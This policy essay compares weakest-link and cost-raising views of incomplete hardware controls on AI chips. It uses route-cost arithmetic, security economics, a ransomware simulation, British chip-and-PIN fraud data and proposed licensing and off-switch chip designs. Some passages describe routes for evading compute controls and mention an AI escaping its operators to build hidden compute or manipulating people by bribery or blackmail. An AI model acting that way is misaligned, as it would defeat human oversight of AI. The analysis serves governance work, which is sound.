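# Partly enforced hardware safety regimes: the weakest-link view and the cost-raising view

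## Partly enforced hardware regimes and the two views of them

A hardware safety regime is a set of rules that devices themselves enforce, by refusing to operate or by sending a report when a safety condition fails. Modest versions are already common. An iPhone blocks unauthorised applications, and many multiplayer games use a security chip in the player's computer to prevent cheating. Researchers and policy institutes have proposed far stricter versions for AI, mostly for AI chips, the specialised processors that developers use to train and run large AI systems.

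No regime of this kind would cover every machine, at least not for many years. Older chips would go on working without the controls, some countries would stay out, and some of the people who run the system would take bribes or be deceived. According to the weakest-link view, a regime with such gaps is only as strong as the easiest way around it, while the cost-raising view is that it still deters, slows or exposes enough attackers to be worth having. An "attacker" here is anyone who tries to get around the rules, from a terrorist group to a firm that wants to skip a licence, and possibly an AI system acting on its own.

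### From proof-checking chips to licences

*Provably safe systems* (Tegmark and Omohundro, 2023) proposes the most ambitious design, in which hardware runs a program only after checking a formal proof that the program will satisfy a written specification. Whoever wants to run the program must supply the proof, a chain of logical steps that a machine can verify. If any step fails, the program does not run. The design relies on the fact that a proof can be extremely hard to find and still be easy to check. One checker the paper cites, for a proof language called MetaMath, is 300 lines long.

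The check does not depend on who wrote the proof, so even an untrusted AI system may write both the program and its proof, but not the checker. Humans control the specification. Programs that carry their own proofs are called proof-carrying code, an idea the computer scientist George Necula developed in the 1990s. Tegmark and Omohundro extend it from programs to physical actions. Their "provable contract" uses secure hardware to check compliance with a formal specification before an action takes place, and "provably compliant hardware" is any hardware that such a contract governs. Drones, factories and DNA synthesisers could work this way. The contract may also accept other evidence, such as a cryptographic signature, and a higher-level contract would determine who can change the rules. A plainer name for the central idea is proof-gated hardware, which runs a program or takes an action only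 after checking a formal proof that the program or action meets a specification.

A strict proof-gated chip would be a heavy burden on honest users because it would not run today's leading AI systems, which are neural networks. Tegmark and Omohundro expect that the programs allowed to run would generally not be neural networks, because the inner workings of a language model look too messy to verify. Somebody would first have to convert what these systems have learned into ordinary code that a proof can cover.

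Hardware-enabled mechanisms require much less. The term covers any function in a chip or its enclosure that verifies, reports or limits how people use the chip. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes four groups. Chips could produce trustworthy reports on a workload, such as how much computation a training run used, without disclosing the developer's model or data. Encrypted links between chips could show how many were working together and cap the number. Location verification would give evidence of roughly where a chip is. Offline licensing would let a chip operate only while it held a valid cryptographic licence.

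The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, had worked out the licence idea a year earlier in *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024). Its design puts a hardened security module on every high-performance data-centre AI chip. The module blocks the chip unless its software is valid and up to date and, where the rules require a licence, the licence is current. The manufacturer or a regulator renews the licence key at intervals. The design does not prove that a program is safe, so a licensed chip will run a dangerous program unless whoever issues the licence has checked for danger beforehand.

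CNAS found in 2024 that chips from AMD, Apple, Intel and Nvidia already had many of the features needed for a hardware safety regime, including "trusted execution environments", protected areas of a processor that can be used to verify what runs inside them. Google was using on-chip functions to verify remotely that nobody had compromised the chips in its data centres. But manufacturers generally had not designed these features to withstand a well-resourced attacker with physical access to the chip, and CNAS estimated that leading firms would need between 18 months and four years to harden them adequately.

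Much was still missing in April 2026, according to a survey by Gomes (2026), *The Open-Weight Paradox*. He describes research prototypes such as TALOS, which continuously checks that a protected program is the approved one and that nobody has cloned it. He also reports that most protected computing still takes place on general-purpose processors, which are too limited for the largest models. In one set of tests he cites, graphics processors of the kind used for AI were on average twelve times as fast. The fullest design he discusses, FlexHEG (flexible hardware-enabled guarantees), is still a proposal. It would enclose an AI chip in a tamper-proof case with a second processor that enforces updatable rules. Proof-gated AI chips are even further off. Tegmark and Omohundro said in 2023 that some of the components did not exist, and they listed a practical theory of provably compliant hardware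 as an open problem.

### Where coverage ends

A route is one complete way for an attacker to reach a forbidden result, such as training a banned model. The regime covers a route if its controls stand somewhere on it, and the regime's coverage is the share of the available routes on which they do. An attacker can sometimes break a control, so a covered route may be passable at a price. On an uncovered route there is no control to break. Such routes are of several kinds:

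- Legacy hardware, meaning devices made before the controls became compulsory and still in working order, will run whatever its owner likes.
- A manufacturer outside the regime can build new chips without the controls, although, as O'Gara and colleagues point out, a few companies such as Nvidia in design and TSMC in fabrication now dominate supply.
- Human intermediaries may open the way themselves, and Tegmark and Omohundro think it likely that advanced AI systems will be able to manipulate people through persuasion, bribery or blackmail.
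- Places that do not take part impose no checks, and both chips and customers can move there.
- The rules may leave some hardware out on purpose, as most proposals do with gaming processors, which some customers have bought in bulk and linked together for AI training in breach of Nvidia's terms of service.

### The weakest-link view

The weakest-link view takes its name from a maxim that Tegmark and Omohundro quote from a lock-picking expert, "Security is only as good as its weakest link". They apply it to the physical security of devices. A chip with a flawless proof checker gives no protection if someone can open the case and bypass the checker, so they want sensors that detect tampering and erase the chip's secret keys. They do not apply the maxim to machines that have no checker, but their main argument for proof carries over to coverage with little change.

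That argument has three steps. First, a computer has a finite number of states, so if no proof exists that it has a certain safety property, there must be some way to violate the property. This step relies on Gödel's completeness theorem, by which any statement true in all models has a proof. Second, a sufficiently powerful AI system may well find the violation. Third, if the system is malicious, or a malicious person controls it, it will exploit the violation. If the property is "nobody anywhere runs an unapproved program on powerful hardware", a single uncovered data centre makes the statement false, regardless of what has been proved about other machines.

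Tegmark and Omohundro therefore call for a global industry standard and a mandate covering all providers of sufficiently powerful hardware. Their guarantee holds only once coverage is complete, so there would be no guarantee during the years it takes to get there. Even a worldwide mandate might not be enough, because an AI system that had escaped its operators and built its own hidden computing facilities would not encounter any of the controls.

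Omohundro made a more general version of the point in a 2024 comment on the internet forum LessWrong, about systems in which engineers combine components with proven properties in unproven ways. He likened this to the "Swiss cheese" approach to security, in which every layer has holes and the designer relies on the holes not lining up. He agreed that it would be better than usual practice and that engineers would probably have to work that way for some time, but "every aspect which is unproven is a potential vulnerability." In another comment, he argued that punishment after the event deters nobody if people or AI systems can launch harmful AI agents anonymously. If he is right, the attackers who matter most don't face the risk of being caught, which is part of what normally discourages evasion.

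### The cost-raising view

Gomes, an adviser to the government of Brazil's Federal District, states the opposing view most directly. He turns to hardware because, when anyone can download an AI model's trained parameters, users can strip out its safeguards in minutes. "Governance need not achieve universal coverage to be effective", he writes, provided that it governs the new chips entering use. Because no mechanism is invulnerable, he judges a regime by whether it makes evasion meaningfully costlier and more complex than it would be without hardware controls. He compares such controls to door locks, which people consider a necessary part of security even though they do not prevent every burglary.

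The comparison is an illustration, and Gomes does not estimate how much costlier evasion would become. It also depends on two features of burglary. A lock protects a household partly because many burglars will settle for another house, and the household generally survives the burglaries that do occur. Neither feature obviously holds when a group is set on one catastrophic act.

He also has a mild regime in mind. It would start with three rules, which are signed records of training runs above a set size, a ban on unauthorised copies of the most capable models, and periodic check-ins. A chip that misses a check-in would lose some capability but not shut down. He says the rules leave developers free to build and train what they like and are meant mainly to make large-scale computing visible. He treats hardware as one layer of protection alongside software safeguards, institutions and legal liability.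 Gaps matter less in such a scheme than in one that people rely on to make a disaster impossible.

Better-known institutions come close to this position without stating it outright. CNAS recommends introducing the controls in stages and holds that early, weaker versions would be useful as an extra precaution on chips bound for places where diversion is likely. Chips that reveal tampering without preventing it could be enough where inspectors can visit occasionally. CNAS is defending controls of partial strength rather than partial coverage, and it warns that on-chip governance will have limited effect without international support.

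O'Gara and colleagues accept larger gaps, since they would leave most hardware uncontrolled by design. They argue that it is more feasible and more desirable to control the handful of developers at the frontier of AI than the many startups and academics who also use AI hardware. Each frontier developer spends hundreds of millions of dollars or more and typically uses very large numbers of advanced chips, in some cases over 100,000. As of 2023, these high-end chips made up less than 0.00025 per cent of all chips produced. The case for this approach is strong if dangerous results require frontier-scale computing, but it weakens as smaller systems become capable of the same harm.

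### Two different questions

Much of the disagreement arises because the two sides ask different questions. Tegmark and Omohundro ask whether a regime guarantees safety, and Gomes asks whether it improves on having no regime. Suppose, purely for illustration, that twenty groups a year would obtain forbidden computing power without controls, and five would under an incomplete regime. The regime would fail to guarantee safety but would prevent fifteen cases a year. One person can consistently say both things, as Omohundro does when he calls layered defences an improvement and every unproven part a vulnerability. He and Tegmark also make cost-raising arguments in their paper. They say that control over AI chips, chip factories and supply chains could limit how fast frontier AI advances, and that components that destroy themselves under attack would make physical attacks less rewarding.

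The two views still disagree, because the stronger form of the weakest-link view holds that an incomplete regime also fails Gomes's test. If an uncovered route costs attackers no more than the covered one used to, all twenty groups will switch to it and the regime will have achieved nothing for its expense.

Whether a partly enforced regime is better than no regime also depends on what would otherwise be in place. CNAS presents on-chip controls partly as a way to reduce the need for sweeping export controls, the legal restrictions on selling advanced chips abroad. O'Gara and colleagues see the same possibility but concede that confidence in the hardware might have to be extremely high before governments rolled back those restrictions, and they expect governments to keep wanting several layers of defence. A partly enforced regime will usually make evasion harder if governments add it to existing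 controls, but it could make evasion easier if it replaces them.

Whether an incomplete regime stops fifteen groups or none therefore depends on the attackers and the routes open to them, and in particular on whether attackers know the cheapest route and can use it. Attackers differ in budget, knowledge and the scale of computing they need, so a gap that serves one may be useless to another. The stock of legacy hardware determines how much computing power stays outside the regime, and for how long. If the authorities can watch the remaining routes, an attacker who switches to one of them still risks detection. Those routes may grow, however, as buyers turned away by the regime begin to pay smugglers and new suppliers. How to judge the result depends on the harm a single evasion could do. Stopping fifteen groups out of twenty is a considerable success against ordinary crime, but it is much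 less reassuring if any one of the other five could cause a catastrophe.

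## How an attacker chooses among covered and uncovered routes

Whether attackers gain anything by switching routes is partly a matter of arithmetic. A route usually has several steps, and the attacker has to complete all of them. Someone who wants to train a banned model on controlled chips may have to find a seller, pay for the chips, ship them and then defeat the controls. The costs of the steps add up, so an obstacle at any step makes the whole route dearer. Routes, by contrast, are alternatives. An attacker needs only one, and a well-informed attacker will take the one with the lowest total. If there are n routes with total costs c1, c2 and so on up to cn, counting money, time and risk together, the cheapest-route cost is

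C* = min(c1, c2, ..., cn)

In the weakest-link view, an attacker takes the cheapest route, which limits what any single control can achieve. Suppose the routes cost c1, c2 and so on, from cheapest to most expensive, and the authorities add h to the cost of the cheapest. The attacker can now pay c1 + h or switch and pay c2. The attacker's minimum cost, C*, therefore rises by h or by the gap c2 − c1, whichever is smaller, so even a very strong control cannot raise it by more than that gap. Adding cost to any other route does not raise C*, because the attacker was not going to use that route.

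### A worked example

Suppose an attacker needs a certain amount of computing power and has four ways to get it. In invented figures and arbitrary units, buying new chips costs 10, buying old chips second-hand costs 14, bribing an intermediary for access costs 25, and building a private chip factory costs 500. A mandate then requires controls on all new chips, which raises the cost of that route to 60 because the attacker must also defeat the controls.

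| What the regime covers | New chips | Old chips | Intermediary | Own factory | C* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 10 | 14 | 25 | 500 | 10 |
| New chips | 60 | 14 | 25 | 500 | 14 |
| New chips, with controls ten times as costly to defeat | 600 | 14 | 25 | 500 | 14 |
| Old chips only | 10 | 40 | 25 | 500 | 10 |
| New and old chips | 60 | 40 | 25 | 500 | 25 |

The mandate adds 50 to the cost of using new chips but only 4 to what the attacker pays. Raising the cost of defeating the controls from 60 to 600 adds nothing more to what the attacker pays. Even a flawless proof checker, of the kind Tegmark and Omohundro want, would leave C* at 14 as long as old chips were for sale. The weakest-link view is right about this, and engineers can waste a great deal of effort perfecting a control that attackers don't need to defeat.

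The mandate still raises C* by 40 per cent, from 10 to 14, so an attacker who values the forbidden result at 12 will now give up. Attackers used new chips because the other routes cost more, so closing the cheapest route can never make their task easier if prices stay fixed. The mandate would have no effect only if another route also cost 10. The cost-raising view is therefore right that a mandate can help without covering every route, but how much it helps depends on the price of old chips and hardly at all on the quality of the controls.

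The example also shows that judging controls one at a time is misleading. Covering new chips alone adds 4 to C*, and covering old chips alone adds nothing, since new ones still cost 10. Covering both adds 15. A regulator who assessed the two measures separately would undervalue controls on new chips and reject controls on old chips as useless. Similarly, strengthening the controls on new chips raises C* only when every other route costs more than 60.

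This limit doesn't apply to obstacles that affect every route. If all four ways of getting computing power required a large electricity supply, and a new rule added 5 to the cost of arranging that supply, each route would cost 5 more and C* would rise by 5. The attacker couldn't avoid the increase by switching routes, so a modest obstacle on a shared step can raise C* more than a formidable control on a single route.

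This reasoning assumes that a single attacker knows the price of every route and that prices stay the same when attackers switch routes. Attackers with different budgets will respond differently, and an uncovered route may become cheaper as suppliers compete for the new business.

### When the defenders are many

The formula describes the attacker's choice and takes the height of each obstacle as given. In practice many governments and companies would each decide how much to spend on enforcement, and economists have studied how such separate decisions combine. Jack Hirshleifer analysed three basic cases, which Hal Varian later applied to the reliability of computer systems. Grossklags, Christin and Chuang, in *Secure or Insure?*, put all three into one framework for computer security. Each defender chooses a level of effort between 0 and 1, and the efforts together produce a common level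 of protection, H:

- In the total-effort case, H is the average of everyone's effort, as with a city wall whose strength depends on what all the citizens put into it.
- In the weakest-link case, H is the lowest effort. A levee that is too low at one point floods everybody behind it.
- In the best-shot case, H is the highest effort. A document that censors want to destroy remains available as long as one computer holding it survives.

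A hardware regime combines all three cases. Obstacles along a single route add up, much as in the total-effort case, but one that is impassable protects the route by itself, as in the best-shot case. Across routes, security depends on the least protected one, as in the weakest-link case. Grossklags and colleagues note in a companion paper, *Security investment (failures) in five economic environments* (2008), that Hirshleifer expected real situations to be mixtures. In their example, a message passes between two computers. An attacker will target the less secure computer until both are well protected, and then turn to the network between them, where there may be many paths to block.

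The companion paper works out what self-interested defenders would do. A defender who starts with wealth M faces an attack with probability p and a loss of L if it succeeds. Effort e costs b per unit. The defender can also spend money on reducing the damage, for instance by keeping backups, which the paper calls self-insurance. Writing s for the amount of self-insurance and k for its unit cost, the defender's expected wealth is

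U = M − pL(1 − s)(1 − H) − be − ks

In the weakest-link case, nobody gains by putting in more effort than the least careful defender, so everyone settles at the same level, which may be low or even zero. Suppose the expected loss pL is 10, full protection costs b = 4 and full self-insurance costs k = 6. Everyone would be best off with full protection. But if the least careful defender starts below two-thirds of full effort, the others do better by switching from protection to self-insurance. The general threshold is (pL − k)/(pL − b).

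The problem gets worse as the number of defenders grows. If each defender independently has a small probability ε of making no effort, the chance that at least one of N defenders does so is 1 − (1 − ε)^N. With ε at 2 per cent, the chance is 18 per cent for ten defenders and 64 per cent for fifty. An agreement that relies on every country's enforcement is therefore much less reliable than any one country in it. Self-insurance also helps little when the loss is a catastrophe that no backup can repair.

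Grossklags and colleagues add a case of their own, the weakest-target game, in which the attacker strikes only the least protected defenders. A defender therefore only needs to be slightly better protected than someone else. In the simplest version, there is no stable set of fixed choices, because the least protected defender can escape attack by protecting slightly more than the next. As a result, defenders usually spend more than is best for them as a group. In a second version, protection also makes an attack less likely to succeed. If protection costs no more than self-insurance in this version, the only stable set of fixed choices is for everyone to protect fully, and no attack succeeds.

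A weakest link and a weakest target differ in who suffers when the attacker gets through. Gomes's door locks are a weakest-target case, since a burglary at one house does not harm the neighbors. A country that strictly enforced hardware controls would be protected in the same way if the damage stayed in the country where the evasion took place. That might be true of some local frauds, but not of a dangerous AI model that could be copied and used anywhere. The strict country would then share the harm and would have gained only the increase in C*, so its enforcement, however good, would be a poor substitute for persuading the laxer country to join.

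### A defender who does not know the weakest link

In the worked example, the regulator knew the price of every route. Real regulators know roughly what their own controls cost but have to guess what each kind of evasion would cost an attacker, and they may discover the cheapest route only when somebody uses it. Böhme and Moore (2010) included this uncertainty in a model they call the iterated weakest link.

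Böhme and Moore compare a defender who can invest only once with one who can add defences after seeing what the attacker does. The defender owns an asset worth $1 million that faces 25 possible threats, and loses $25,000 in each successful attack. A separate defence is available against each threat. The defender expects the cheapest attack to cost the attacker $15,000, the next $16,000, and so on in steps of $1,000, but the true costs, which the attacker knows, may differ. In each round the defender decides which threats to block, and the attacker uses the cheapest one left open if it is profitable.

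| Uncertainty about attack costs | One chance: defences built | One chance: rounds with an attack | Repeated chances: defences built in advance | Repeated chances: rounds with an attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11 | 0% | 11 | 0% |
| Level 1 | 12 | 2.4% | 9 | 6.1% |
| Level 4 | 0 | 100% | 7 | 15.7% |
| Level 8 | 0 | 100% | 3 | 32.7% |

With no uncertainty, the defender blocks eleven threats, the same number as cost the attacker $25,000 or less, and suffers no attacks. The defender does not need to block the other fourteen, which supports the cost-raising view. Coverage can be far from complete if every open route costs the attacker more than a successful attack is worth.

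As uncertainty about the weak points grows, a defender with only one chance to invest does best to buy slightly more protection at first, then none once the money is too likely to be spent in the wrong place. A defender who can respond later does better to start with fewer defences, see which weak points are attacked and block those. At the first level of uncertainty, this approach lets through more attacks but raises the net return on security spending from 31 to 53 per cent. Böhme and Moore conclude that some breaches may be side effects of a sensible strategy rather than proof of incompetence.

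Applied to hardware, the model supports a regime that starts with the obviously cheap routes and extends its coverage as evasion comes to light. But this works only if the defender notices the attack, survives it and can add the missing defence afterwards. A defender can accept losing $25,000 on a $1 million asset to gain information, but cannot accept a catastrophe. Adding the defence may also be slow, as CNAS's estimate for hardening chips suggests, and the chips sold in the meantime become legacy hardware. Böhme and Moore find that when defences require a large initial investment, a moderately uncertain defender should build more of them in advance. Their model also counts only the defender's own losses, and they accept that governments may have to intervene where weak security harms other people.

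### A simulation of mandatory minimums

If separate defenders underinvest, a government could require all of them to meet a minimum standard. *Voluntary Investment, Mandatory Minimums, or Cyber Insurance* (Hastings and Sethumadhavan, USENIX Security Symposium, 2025) tests that policy in a simulation of ransomware attacks, in which criminals lock a victim's data and demand payment. The simulation has 5,000 companies, 50 criminal groups and 200 insurers, with starting values drawn largely from industry data. In each round, a company invests in security, buys insurance or does nothing, depending on which option has the lowest expected loss. Each criminal group then draws 100 companies at random and attacks those it expects to profit from, if it can afford the attempt.

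A company that invests 1 per cent of its resources every round, roughly the real-world average, has a 28 per cent chance of stopping an attack. When investment was voluntary, the companies lost everything in all 100 runs of the simulation. With a compulsory minimum of 1 per cent, they still lost everything, although most of the money went on security rather than to the criminals. With a 2 per cent minimum, the attacks died out. The companies kept a sizeable part of their wealth and spent less on security in total, because the game settled quickly. Higher minimums also ended the attacks but cost more than necessary.

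Timing explains the sharp difference between the 1 and 2 per cent minimums. The average company's chance of stopping an attack eventually passed 70 per cent under both, but this took about 600 rounds at 1 per cent and only about 10 at 2 per cent. During the delay at 1 per cent, attackers made enough money from the weakest companies to attack the strong ones. At 2 per cent, most companies became expensive to attack before the attackers had enough money to do so. The weakest-link pattern emerged from the attackers' behaviour rather than from a rule built into the model, and Hastings and Sethumadhavan take this as evidence that security in general is a weakest-link game.

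The result supports a compulsory standard over voluntary adoption, but not the strictest version of the weakest-link view. When every company had moderate protection, enough to stop about seven attacks in ten, attacks became too expensive and ended. The simulation did not test a mix of defenders with excellent protection and defenders who are exempt, which is closer to a regime with strict controls on new chips and none on old ones.

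The 2 per cent figure should not be applied to other settings. Hastings and Sethumadhavan do not claim that their model is strictly realistic, and they point out that real companies plainly do not lose all their wealth to ransomware. Most of the runs leave out economic growth. When they let company wealth grow by 1 per cent or more each round, the companies outgrew their losses even though their security fell to nothing. The model also describes many separate victims, whereas a hardware regime has to guard many routes to one forbidden result. It still adds to the formula for C* a reason why weak points may matter beyond their own cost, which is that attackers can use what they gain from them to finance attacks on stronger points.

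### Chip and PIN in Britain

British payment cards show how attackers behaved when a real regime covered one large route and left others open. The chip-and-PIN system replaced the shopper's signature on a paper slip with a four-digit code, typed into a terminal that reads a chip on the card. It began operating on 1 January 2005 and became compulsory in equipped shops on 14 February 2006, according to Pinsent Masons' *Chip and PIN hits credit card fraud says APACS*. APACS was the trade association for British payments.

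The regime had two large gaps. British cards still carried a magnetic stripe, which criminals could copy and use in countries that had not adopted the chip. And purchases by internet, phone or post, which the industry calls card-not-present purchases, did not use the chip. In the terms of the worked example, the authorities had greatly raised the cost of one route and left two others unchanged.

APACS's figures for losses by type from 2004 to 2008 appear in Electronic Payments International, a trade publication. Figures for later years come from the *Annual Fraud Report 2026* (2026) by UK Finance, the trade body that now represents British banks. The table's total for 2004 is double the loss for the first half of that year, and its total for 2006 is calculated from the increase that APACS reported for 2007. The rows do not add up to the totals because the table leaves out some smaller types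 of fraud.

| Losses on UK cards, £ million | 2004 | 2006 | 2008 | 2016 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lost or stolen card | 114.4 | 68.5 | 54.1 | 96.3 | 109.8 |
| Counterfeit card | 129.7 | 98.6 | 169.8 | 36.9 | 4.7 |
| Card not present | 150.8 | 212.7 | 328.4 | 432.3 | 423.5 |
| All card fraud | about 505 | about 428 | 609.9 | 618.1 | 594.9 |
| Losses as a share of card spending | 0.141% | 0.095% | 0.12% | 0.084% | 0.057% |

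Chip and PIN greatly reduced fraud on the route it covered. APACS put losses on face-to-face purchases in British shops at £218.8 million in 2004 and £73 million in 2007, a fall of two-thirds. Fraud elsewhere began to grow almost at once. Pinsent Masons reported in *Chip and PIN sends card fraud online in the UK* that total card losses fell from £252.6 million in the first half of 2004 to £219.4 million in the first half of 2005, while card-not-present losses rose from £70.2 million to £90.6 million. APACS said at the time that the new system had forced criminals to move online.

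Fraud moved abroad a little later. Losses on British cards in other countries rose by 77 per cent in 2007, to £207.6 million, and the United States was the top location, according to FashionCapital's *Fraud the Facts 2008* (2008), a summary of APACS's annual figures. In the first half of 2008, fraud abroad accounted for 40 per cent of all card losses. Leyden, in *UK banking fraud losses rise to £301.7m*, attributes the fraud abroad to tactics such as using copied cards in foreign machines that read only the magnetic stripe. Böhme and Moore, whose main example is British cards, suggest that face-to-face fraud in shops had been the weakest link. They say the banks correctly expected losses from lost and stolen cards to drop within Britain once customers had to enter a code, but did not foresee how quickly criminals would change tactics.

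Total losses therefore fell for two years and then rose above their old level. ITPro's *Card fraud abroad up claims APACS* reports that they rose by 25 per cent in 2007, to £535.2 million, and ITPro's *Card-not-present fraud up 13 per cent* reports that they reached £609.9 million in 2008. On these figures alone, displacement seems to have cancelled the benefit within four years of the launch.

But people were also using their cards more, so the total overstates the failure. Finextra's *UK online banking crime rises as card and cheque fraud falls* gives losses as 0.141 per cent of card spending in 2004 and 0.095 per cent in 2006. By 2008 the share had risen to 0.12 per cent, according to MPA's *2008 fraud figures announced by APACS*. Roughly half of the early improvement had gone. Losses as a share of spending are a better measure than total losses, although they don't separate the effect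 of chip and PIN from everything else that changed in those years.

It is also uncertain how much of the new fraud was displacement. Between 2004 and 2007, annual losses in British shops fell by £145.8 million and card-not-present losses rose by £139.7 million. The two figures are close, but Finextra's *Card fraud abroad pushes UK losses up 25%* reports APACS's argument that the rise should be judged against a huge increase in online and telephone shopping. APACS had an interest in defending the system it had promoted, but its point is fair, and some of the card-not-present fraud would have happened without chip and PIN.

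The two gaps changed very differently over time. APACS expected fraud abroad to decline as more countries adopted chips, and it was right about counterfeit cards. Losses from counterfeits fell from £169.8 million in 2008 to £4.7 million in 2025. UK Finance attributes this 97 per cent drop to chip technology in Britain and its spread around the world. British cards already had the control, but it became effective against copied cards only when other countries closed the alternative route. In the worked example, covering old chips similarly made the controls on new ones more valuable.

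No such remedy existed for card-not-present fraud, which made up 71 per cent of card losses in 2025. Banks have since added further checks, including one-time passcodes for online payments, but criminals get round these by tricking customers into revealing the codes. Even so, UK Finance credits the added checks with reducing the average loss per case from £300 in 2016 to £132 in 2025. Over the same period the number of cases rose from 1.4 million to 3.2 million, so the total loss hardly changed.

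Criminals also take money without using a card, by persuading account holders to send it to them directly, which the industry calls authorised fraud. Losses of this kind rose from £420.7 million in 2020 to £576.4 million in 2025, almost as much as all card fraud. UK Finance's figures do not show whether the same criminals moved from one crime to the other, and much of the recent growth comes from investment scams, which may have grown for unrelated reasons. But a bank that looked only at its card losses would miss any such movement, just as a hardware regulator who counted only tampered chips would miss attackers moving to other routes.

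## Attackers' budgets, knowledge and scale

Attackers differ in how much they can spend and in how much the forbidden result is worth to them. An attacker will go ahead only if both amounts are at least C*, the cost of the cheapest route. Raising C* therefore excludes everyone whose budget or expected gain is below the new level, even if several routes stay open. This is the main formal argument for the cost-raising view. If N(x) is the number of attackers willing and able to pay at least x, a regime that raises C* from a to b excludes N(a) − N(b) of them.

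Suppose that 100 attackers face the prices in the worked example, where new chips cost 10, old chips 14 and a bribed intermediary 25. Thirty can pay at least 10 but less than 14, forty can pay at least 14 but less than 25, and thirty can pay 25 or more. Without a regime, all 100 can act. Controls on new chips raise C* to 14, and 70 can still act. If the regime covers old chips as well, C* rises to 25 and 30 can still act.

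The benefit depends on attackers' budgets. The first price increase, of 4, excludes 30 attackers, and the second, of 11, excludes another 40. If all 100 attackers could pay 25, the two measures together would exclude nobody. A regulator therefore needs some idea of attackers' budgets and the price of each route.

The 30 who remain also get less for their money. A budget of 100 would have bought ten lots of computing power at the original price but buys only four at 25. A regime that can't stop a rich attacker may therefore still shrink or delay the project. This helps if the forbidden result takes a great deal of computing, but very little if one lot is enough.

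### When the open route is scarce

So far, anyone with 14 to spend could buy old chips. Suppose instead that the regime covers only new chips and there are only enough old chips for 20 attackers. Seventy attackers can pay 14, so they bid against one another. The richest 30 will pay up to 25, because a bribe would cost them that much. There aren't enough old chips for all 30, so the price rises to 25, which the other 40 can't afford. Twenty of the richest 30 buy old chips and the other ten pay bribes, so 30 attackers can act, the same number as if the regime had also covered old chips.

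| Number of attackers the old chips can supply | Price of old chips | Attackers able to act |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 25 | 30 |
| 50 | between 14 and 25 | 50 |
| 70 or more | 14 | 70 |

If the old chips can supply K attackers, the number able to act is max(30, min(K, 70)). Leaving a route uncovered does not increase this number when the route can supply no more attackers than could have afforded the next route anyway. The weakest-link view, in its simple form, treats any open route as a complete failure, regardless of how many people can use it.

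The result depends on a competitive market in which everyone wants the same amount. An attacker who stocked up before the price rose would have paid only 14. The higher price may also attract new sellers. A stock that can supply 20 large projects can also supply 2,000 projects that each need a hundredth as much, so scarcity gives little protection against attackers who need little.

### Fixed and per-unit costs

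In the example, an attacker who buys new chips must spend another 50 to defeat the controls. The effect of that obstacle depends on whether the attacker pays the 50 once or a little at a time. The cost of evading the controls on n chips is

F + un

where F is the fixed cost of finding a way around them and u is the cost of applying it to each chip.

Suppose the whole 50 is a fixed cost and anyone can copy the method free of charge. The first attacker pays 60, but each later attacker pays only 10, for the chips. C* falls back to 10 and all 100 attackers can act, although every new chip still has its controls. No single attacker would spend 50 on the method to avoid paying 14 for old chips. But a seller could charge each buyer nearly 4, the difference between 14 and 10, and would cover the cost with thirteen buyers. If the regime also covered old chips, the method would save each buyer up to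 15 and the seller would need only four buyers. Closing other routes therefore increases the reward for finding a defeat that others can copy.

C* stays up if attackers must defeat every chip separately, because each new attacker has to pay in full. Say the project in the example needs 1,000 chips and each costs 0.05 to defeat. It pays 50, as before, and so does the next attacker. But a group that needs 10 chips pays only 0.5, while a developer who needs 100,000 pays 5,000. Per-unit costs therefore fall most heavily on large projects, whereas fixed costs are hardest on small ones, which have fewer chips to spread them over. A regime meant to control frontier-scale training should aim for high per-unit costs, but these will do little if a handful of chips is dangerous.

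In *How Much Security is Enough to Stop a Thief?*, Stuart Schechter and Michael Smith of Harvard analyse the fixed-cost problem for ordinary software. They measure a system's security by its "cost to break", the cost of finding and exploiting a vulnerability in it. A company that uses the same software as thousands of others may not be safe even if breaking in would cost more than a thief could steal from it, because the thief will compare the cost with the proceeds from all of them. AI chips of the same model present the same problem.

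Their formula for the value of an exploit, meaning a working method of attack, to a thief who robs one victim after another is

E = (sL − qJ) / d

Here s is the chance that a theft succeeds, L is the value of the loot, q is the chance of conviction and J is the cost of the punishment. Each use of an exploit also has a probability d of revealing it, after which the defenders fix the flaw, so the thief can expect to use it 1/d times. With invented figures of s = 0.8, L = 10, q = 0.02 and J = 50, each theft brings in sL − qJ = 7 on average. If d is 0.1, the exploit is worth 70, and a thief would spend 50 to find it. Doubling d to 0.2 cuts the exploit's value to 35, so the search is no longer worth 50, even though the higher risk of discovery does not prevent the first use.

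*weakest link fallacy*, a short essay on the website of Radboud University in the Netherlands, applies similar reasoning to cards. If card readers store a regularly updated list of abused card numbers, a criminal can reuse a compromised card only for a short time. Hardware is harder to fix, since a software update can't change a circuit in chips that customers already own. *The Days Before Zero Day* (Heitzenrater, Böhme and Simpson, 2016) quotes estimates that even in software, fixing a fault once a system is in use costs 100 to 1,000 times as much as fixing it when engineers are drawing up the requirements.

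A thief may also automate the attack and hit many victims before anyone can repair the flaw. Schechter and Smith assume that such a thief loses all the loot if any break-in goes wrong. If each extra victim adds one percentage point to that risk, the thief does best to stop at about 50 victims, with roughly an even chance of getting away. The added risk is much smaller when victims have the same defences, because a method that gets past one will probably get past the rest. Schechter and Smith therefore recommend varied defences.

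### An off-switch in thousands of parts

A recent chip design is meant to make attackers bear the cost of physical tampering again for each chip. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) proposes scattering thousands of small "security blocks" through every AI chip. Each block controls a simple but essential operation, such as addition or data routing. It has a usage allowance, which is zero when the chip is switched on. Every operation uses up some of the allowance, and the block stops its part of the chip when none is left. To get more, the block generates a random number, whoever authorises the chip's use signs a licence for that number, and the block checks the signature. The number changes each time, so old licences can't be reused.

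An attacker would have to disable most of the blocks without damaging the circuits around them. Petrie argues that this reverses the usual position in computer security, where the defender has to succeed every time and the attacker only once. His argument fits the way obstacles add up when there are thousands of them on a single route. Each block needs fewer than 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 of them would take up about 0.5 per cent of a chip such as Nvidia's H100.

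The design is meant to stop a secret project with $1 billion and considerable expertise from unlocking 10,000 chips or more. If each chip had 10,000 blocks, the project would have to disable over 50 million blocks. Even if it spent nothing on the chips, it could afford less than $20 a block. Petrie treats a state that openly tries to unlock chips in its possession as a harder case, partly because it may have helped to design or manufacture them.

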